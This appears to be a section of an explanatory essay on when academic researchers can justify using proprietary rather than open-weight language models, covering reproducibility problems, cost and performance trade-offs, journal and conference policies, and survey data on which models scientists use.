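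## When a proprietary model is justified, and how the argument was received

Spirling returned to the subject in a two-page comment with Alexis Palmer and the computer scientist Noah Smith, published in the first issue of *Nature Computational Science* for 2024. Its title states a rule for individual researchers: using a proprietary model in academic research "requires explicit justification".

Under the 2024 rule, open models are the default and need no justification. Researchers may use a proprietary model if they give their reasons, and reviewers can judge whether those reasons are good.

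This rule mostly applies the 2023 position, which apparently wasn't a ban either, and does little to weaken it. A researcher can answer the original complaint about reproducibility with a methodological reason, for example that the study is about ChatGPT itself. That kind of reason doesn't answer the other original complaint, that a company may have trained its model on children's messages. A researcher who takes that complaint seriously would have to argue that the study is valuable enough to outweigh it.

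Some readers have read the 2024 comment as stricter than its title. Michaelov and colleagues list it among works that question whether commercial systems have any place in research. The rule may also achieve very little, because an author can satisfy it with a stock sentence about "state-of-the-art performance". Reviewers need some account of which reasons are good.

### What a closed model is good enough for

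The fullest account so far comes from Michaelov and colleagues, ten researchers who mostly study language and cognition. One of them works for EleutherAI, which releases open models. The group describes three ways a closed model can undermine a scientific claim.

Updates and retirements cause the versioning problem by making results hard to reproduce. The GPT-3.5 versions that passed and failed the prime-number test in 2023 are no longer available, so nobody can run new tests to find out what changed between them.

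The credit assignment problem is that a closed product may contain more than a language model, so researchers cannot tell which part produced a result. A model does better at arithmetic when connected to a calculator, so if a closed product gets its sums right, an outsider doesn't know whether the model has learned arithmetic or is using a calculator.

The information restriction problem is that closed models return text, while many experiments need the probability the model assigned to each possible word. One such experiment describes Marissa, who forgot to bring a pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. Researchers test whether the model gives a higher probability to "leaves", which would be unusual but would work, than to "water", which would not. The model's most likely answer may be neither word. Asking it to choose between the two is a different test,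 because its written answer may not match its probabilities.

How much these problems matter depends on what the researcher wants to show:

| Aim of the study | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a solution that others can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure a model's performance | Only if the versioning problem is solved | Yes |
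| Compare models | Only if the versioning and credit assignment problems are solved | Yes |
| Explain a model's behaviour from its output | Only if all three problems are solved | Yes |
| Study a model's internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes; it may also take training data or code |

A closed model is easiest to justify when it produces a solution that others can check, such as a mathematical proof. If each step follows, it doesn't matter which model found the proof or whether that model still exists. The case is a little weaker when researchers use a closed model to show that a system can do a task, which Michaelov and colleagues call an existence proof. Once the company retires the model, the researchers' own record may be the only evidence. But they are claiming only that some system did the task once.

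The conditions in the middle rows are hard to meet. To solve the versioning problem, a company would have to let researchers choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period, and give trustworthy assurances that it will do both. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that did all this, so in practice a closed model is not good enough for most studies of how models perform or why.

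Their table is about research on models, but a political scientist labelling 1,000 manifesto sentences is studying parties. The versioning problem still applies fully to the labels, because the model is the measuring instrument. Credit assignment matters much less, because the political scientist doesn't need to know whether the model or a filter produced the label "left" as long as it is correct. Probabilities would be useful but not essential. For example, if they showed that the model barely preferred "left" to "neither" for a sentence, someone could check that sentence by hand.

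Michaelov and colleagues turn their analysis into a checklist for authors. Authors can use it to check whether any main claim depends on how a model behaves in general, whether the model is identified, stable and available to others, and whether enough is known about it to support the claim. They think reviewers may reject a paper that uses a closed model without addressing these problems. This strengthens the 2024 rule, because authors could not answer the questions with a stock sentence about performance.

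### Performance and cost

The most capable models are still proprietary, and researchers may see a professional advantage in using them. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines the use of foundation models, which are large models trained once and then adapted to many tasks. Papers that used larger models appeared in higher-impact journals and received more citations, after the researchers accounted for field and year. The models may not be the cause, because well-funded groups may be more likely both to use large models and to publish in prominent journals.

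Michaelov and colleagues reply that it is generally wrong to choose a closed model on reported performance alone, because nobody can compare it reliably with other models. This is a fair warning about published scores, but the manifesto researcher can test both models directly on 200 sentences labelled by hand. If the proprietary model gets 180 right and the open one 160, the researcher can expect about 100 errors in the full set with the proprietary model and 200 with the open one. That seems a respectable reason to use the proprietary model, if the researcher reports the comparison and publishes all the labels.

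The difference in performance will often be too small to justify a proprietary model. In a test on nine labelling tasks from management research, for each task at least one open-weight model showed no statistically detectable difference in performance. The test could have missed small differences, though, and a researcher has to try several models to find the one that works. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which open-weight models were competitive at summarising medical evidence, making clinical decisions and extracting findings from radiology reports. Researchers can also combine models. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that an ensemble of open-weight models recovered much of the precision lost in correcting a regression with hand labels. The performance argument for proprietary models is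 therefore stronger for difficult tasks than for the routine labelling that Spirling's own field does most.

Running an open model takes hardware and skill. Salgado and colleagues estimate that loading Qwen-8B, a small model from Alibaba, takes about 8 gigabytes of memory, and using it takes more. Many laptops have enough. At the same precision, a model with 70 billion parameters, such as the larger Apertus, would need about 70 gigabytes, which few personal computers have. Renting a suitable machine for ten hours would cost between $5 and $15 at the prices Timoneda and Vallejo Vera give. For a single labelling study, the money is probably a smaller obstacle than learning to set up the machine.

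Michaelov and colleagues point to software that runs many models with the same code, and to public services in the United States and Europe that give researchers free access to the inner workings of widely used open-weight models. They also recommend companies that host open-weight models cheaply, and say these companies solve the versioning problem. This claim is too optimistic, given how often labels changed between runs when Higton and colleagues used hosted models.

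Michaelov and colleagues add that cheap access doesn't help if it leads to unreliable conclusions. This is a good answer to a well-funded laboratory that wants to save trouble, but it is harsher on a student with no budget or technical support, who may have to choose between a free chatbot and no study at all. Such a student could reasonably justify using the chatbot by its cost, but would need to limit the study's claims accordingly.

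### Commercial products and purity tests

Some research has to use a proprietary model because the product itself is the subject. Hundreds of millions of people use commercial chatbots, and a study of whether chatbots change voters' opinions would be less informative if it tested a model that no voter uses. Similarly, if a popular product gives dangerous advice, that matters even if the company later changes the product and nobody can repeat the conversation. Michaelov and colleagues accept both kinds of study, though they want authors to explain the choice. Authors should also not assume that findings about one month's product will hold for the next.

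Others may worry that a rule about which models researchers use will become a test of virtue. In *Purity Tests for Academic Research Are Dirty*, the political scientist Williams criticises colleagues who insist that everyone must use language models and those who insist that nobody should. Williams thinks academics should judge research by whether it is good, replicable and rigorous, and stop making one another apologise for how they work. The essay is about whether to use language models at all, but its objection applies easily to the choice between open and proprietary ones.

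The objection has some force against a blanket rule that researchers must justify using proprietary models. Williams writes code by hand and has Claude, a proprietary model, add the explanatory comments. Having to justify that would not make the work more reproducible, since anyone can run the code without Claude. But replicability is one of Williams's own standards, and the choice of model affects it directly when the model produces the data. The rule is easiest to defend if it applies only in those cases, or when the study makes claims about the model itself.

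Timoneda and Vallejo Vera similarly complain that critics hold language models to a higher standard than older methods. This is a reason to accept some variation in a model's labels, but not to choose a proprietary model, which its owner can withdraw, over a comparable open model that researchers can keep.

### Who took up the argument

ChemistryViews brought Spirling's comment to chemists, but the comment has most clearly influenced political scientists and Spirling's own collaborators. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera cite it and make open-weight models central to their advice for social scientists. McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to psychology in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, which recommends that researchers prioritise open models and standardise how they report their methods. Palmer also worked on the 2024 comment and the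 six-month replication experiment, so the paper is more a continuation of that work than an independent endorsement.

Social scientists elsewhere took up the issue at about the same time. Ollion and colleagues published their comment in the first 2024 issue of *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Its title refers to "dangers", but the comment discusses both the merits and the limits of proprietary models.

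Other researchers reached a similar view from their own experience. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) presents the differing opinions of four groups. The group around the cognitive scientist Eric Schulz reported that, while revising a paper, they could no longer reproduce their initial results, probably because the company providing the model had changed it. They call open-source models "the obvious solution" and want them to become the primary tool for scientific inquiry. They also say researchers could use local models to help with peer review without sending confidential manuscripts to a company.

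The same group disclosed that they had GPT-4 write the first draft of their contribution from meeting notes. This raises little concern about reproducibility, because the draft contained no measurement to rerun and readers can judge the finished argument without GPT-4. It is harder to reconcile with Spirling's complaint about consent, which applies to a company's model whatever the researcher uses it for.

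Open weights would not satisfy Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who formed another of the four groups. They think researchers who want to understand their results should avoid systems as opaque as large language models, and they prefer small models built and tested for one task. They also reject using language models as annotators. The later comparison by Nakamura and colleagues, in which recent models performed well compared with doctoral students, counts against a general ban on annotation. The objection to opacity is harder to dismiss, since someone who has a model's billions of weights may still be unable to say why it gave a sentence a particular label.

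The linguist Styler is stricter than Spirling, calling open models "the only possible future" of AI for actual scientific work in *Open 'AI' models are the future*. Styler, too, complains of being unable to confirm that today's model is the same as yesterday's. Several researchers ran into this problem separately, which is better evidence that it is real than many citations of one comment would be.

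### Rules for authors and reviewers

Computational linguists were early to turn such concerns into rules. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for conferences in the field, has adopted guidance close to the rule that Anna Rogers proposed shortly before Spirling's comment appeared. Michaelov and colleagues report that the guidance tells reviewers not to ask authors to use closed models as baselines, and they knew of no other research venue with a policy on the study of closed models.

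The guidance protects authors who work only with open models, but it does not stop anyone from using a closed one. The Association for Computational Linguistics' ethics policy goes slightly further by encouraging authors who need language models to use "ethically-sourced and open models". It is one of the few policies to address the ethical complaint about training data as well as the one about reproducibility.

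Software engineers have settled on a compromise that requires an open model alongside the proprietary one. They had reason to worry about reproducibility. Baltes and colleagues cite a check of 85 papers from two leading conferences in 2024. Eighteen of these had used OpenAI models and shared their materials, but only five had shared enough to rerun the study, and none of the five reruns fully reproduced the original results. Some of these failures came from missing files, which using an open model would not have fixed. The guidelines by Baltes and 21 co-authors make eight recommendations, one of which is to include an open model as a baseline. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) proposes the same for studies with proprietary models, and recommends that researchers using open models preserve their full software environment.

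In the manifesto study, the researcher would run both models and publish both sets of labels. Suppose the proprietary model labels 420 sentences "left", the open one labels 405, and they agree on 930 of the 1,000. After the company retires its model, a second researcher can still rerun the open one and get about 405. That would confirm that the texts and code are sound, and the published labels would show which 70 sentences the models labeled differently. If the link between ideology and votes appears with both sets, the finding doesn't depend on the retired model, but the study hardly needed that model either. If the link appears only with the proprietary labels, readers know that the finding depends on the choice of model, but they can't tell from the open baseline which model was right.

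The data science journal *Patterns* adopted a similar policy in September 2026. In *Don't black box your research*, its editors, Alvarado and Hufton (2026), "strongly prefer" research based on open-source models or, at minimum, work replicated with at least one open-weight model. They base the policy on the tutorial by Dunn and colleagues in the same issue and do not mention Spirling. They promise flexibility for papers on the social impact of AI, because repeating such a study with an open model might be impossible or might answer a different question. They also warn about research products whose makers do not disclose which model they use, which leaves authors unable to name the model they would need to justify.

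### Which models researchers use

Liao, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) surveyed 816 published authors for *LLMs as Research Tools*, and 81% had used language models in their research. Overall, respondents said they preferred models from open-source or non-profit sources to those from for-profit companies. (Several of the survey team work at Ai2, a non-profit that releases open models.) Respondents most commonly used language models to find information and edit, and least commonly to analyse or generate data.

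Published papers better show which models researchers choose when the model is part of the study. Wolfrath and colleagues searched the abstracts of biomedical articles published from 2022 to March 2026 and counted 8,931 uses of the 50 most common models. Commercial closed models accounted for 77.7% and open-weight models for 12.2%. The rest were products that could not be traced to a version. OpenAI alone accounted for almost two thirds.

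In about 42% of the cases, the company had retired the model before the article appeared or was due to retire it within two years. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out after that. Peer review can therefore take up much of the time a model is available. Wolfrath and colleagues used a dated version of GPT-4o to extract the names of the models, and checked 50 of the results by hand. They acknowledge the irony only in passing, but their article shows that proprietary models can be convenient even for researchers documenting their drawbacks.

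Open-weight models are quickly gaining ground across the sciences. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles and found 157,446, published between January 2023 and June 2026, that used a language model as a tool or studied one. Papers that used only one family of models are the most informative, because the researchers had to choose. OpenAI's GPT family fell from 80.9% of these papers in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026, when 44.0% used an open-weight family. Among papers that used several families, 87.2% already included an open-weight one. A rule requiring an open baseline would therefore greatly change applied work that relies on one model but have little effect on studies that compare models.

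Dunivin's 44.0% is much higher than the 12.2% in biomedicine, but it covers only 2026 and includes computer science, while the biomedical figure goes back to 2022. Trišović and colleagues found that 78% of the foundation models scientists had adopted since 2019 were open, but most of the use they recorded was of models that analyse images, so the figure is weak evidence about language models. In their data, the use of closed models grew by 423% a year from 2020 to 2023, as large language models arrived, compared with 24% for open models.

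Price, performance and language probably explain more of the recent rise of open-weight models than arguments like Spirling's do. Among 2026 papers that used only one model family, Dunivin found that Chinese families made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices, and that Alibaba's Qwen alone made up half. Researchers at Chinese institutions were much more likely than others to choose a Chinese open-weight model, but no more likely to choose an open-weight model from elsewhere. If they had been choosing openness for its own sake, they should have favoured both. Papers with no visible Chinese connection still accounted for about 40% of the rise.

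Others have the same chance to rerun a study that used Qwen whether the researcher chose it for its low price or on principle, provided the researcher reports the version and keeps the weights. Motive matters more for whether researchers keep using open-weight models. Those who use them because companies currently offer good ones at a low price may go back to proprietary models when that changes.
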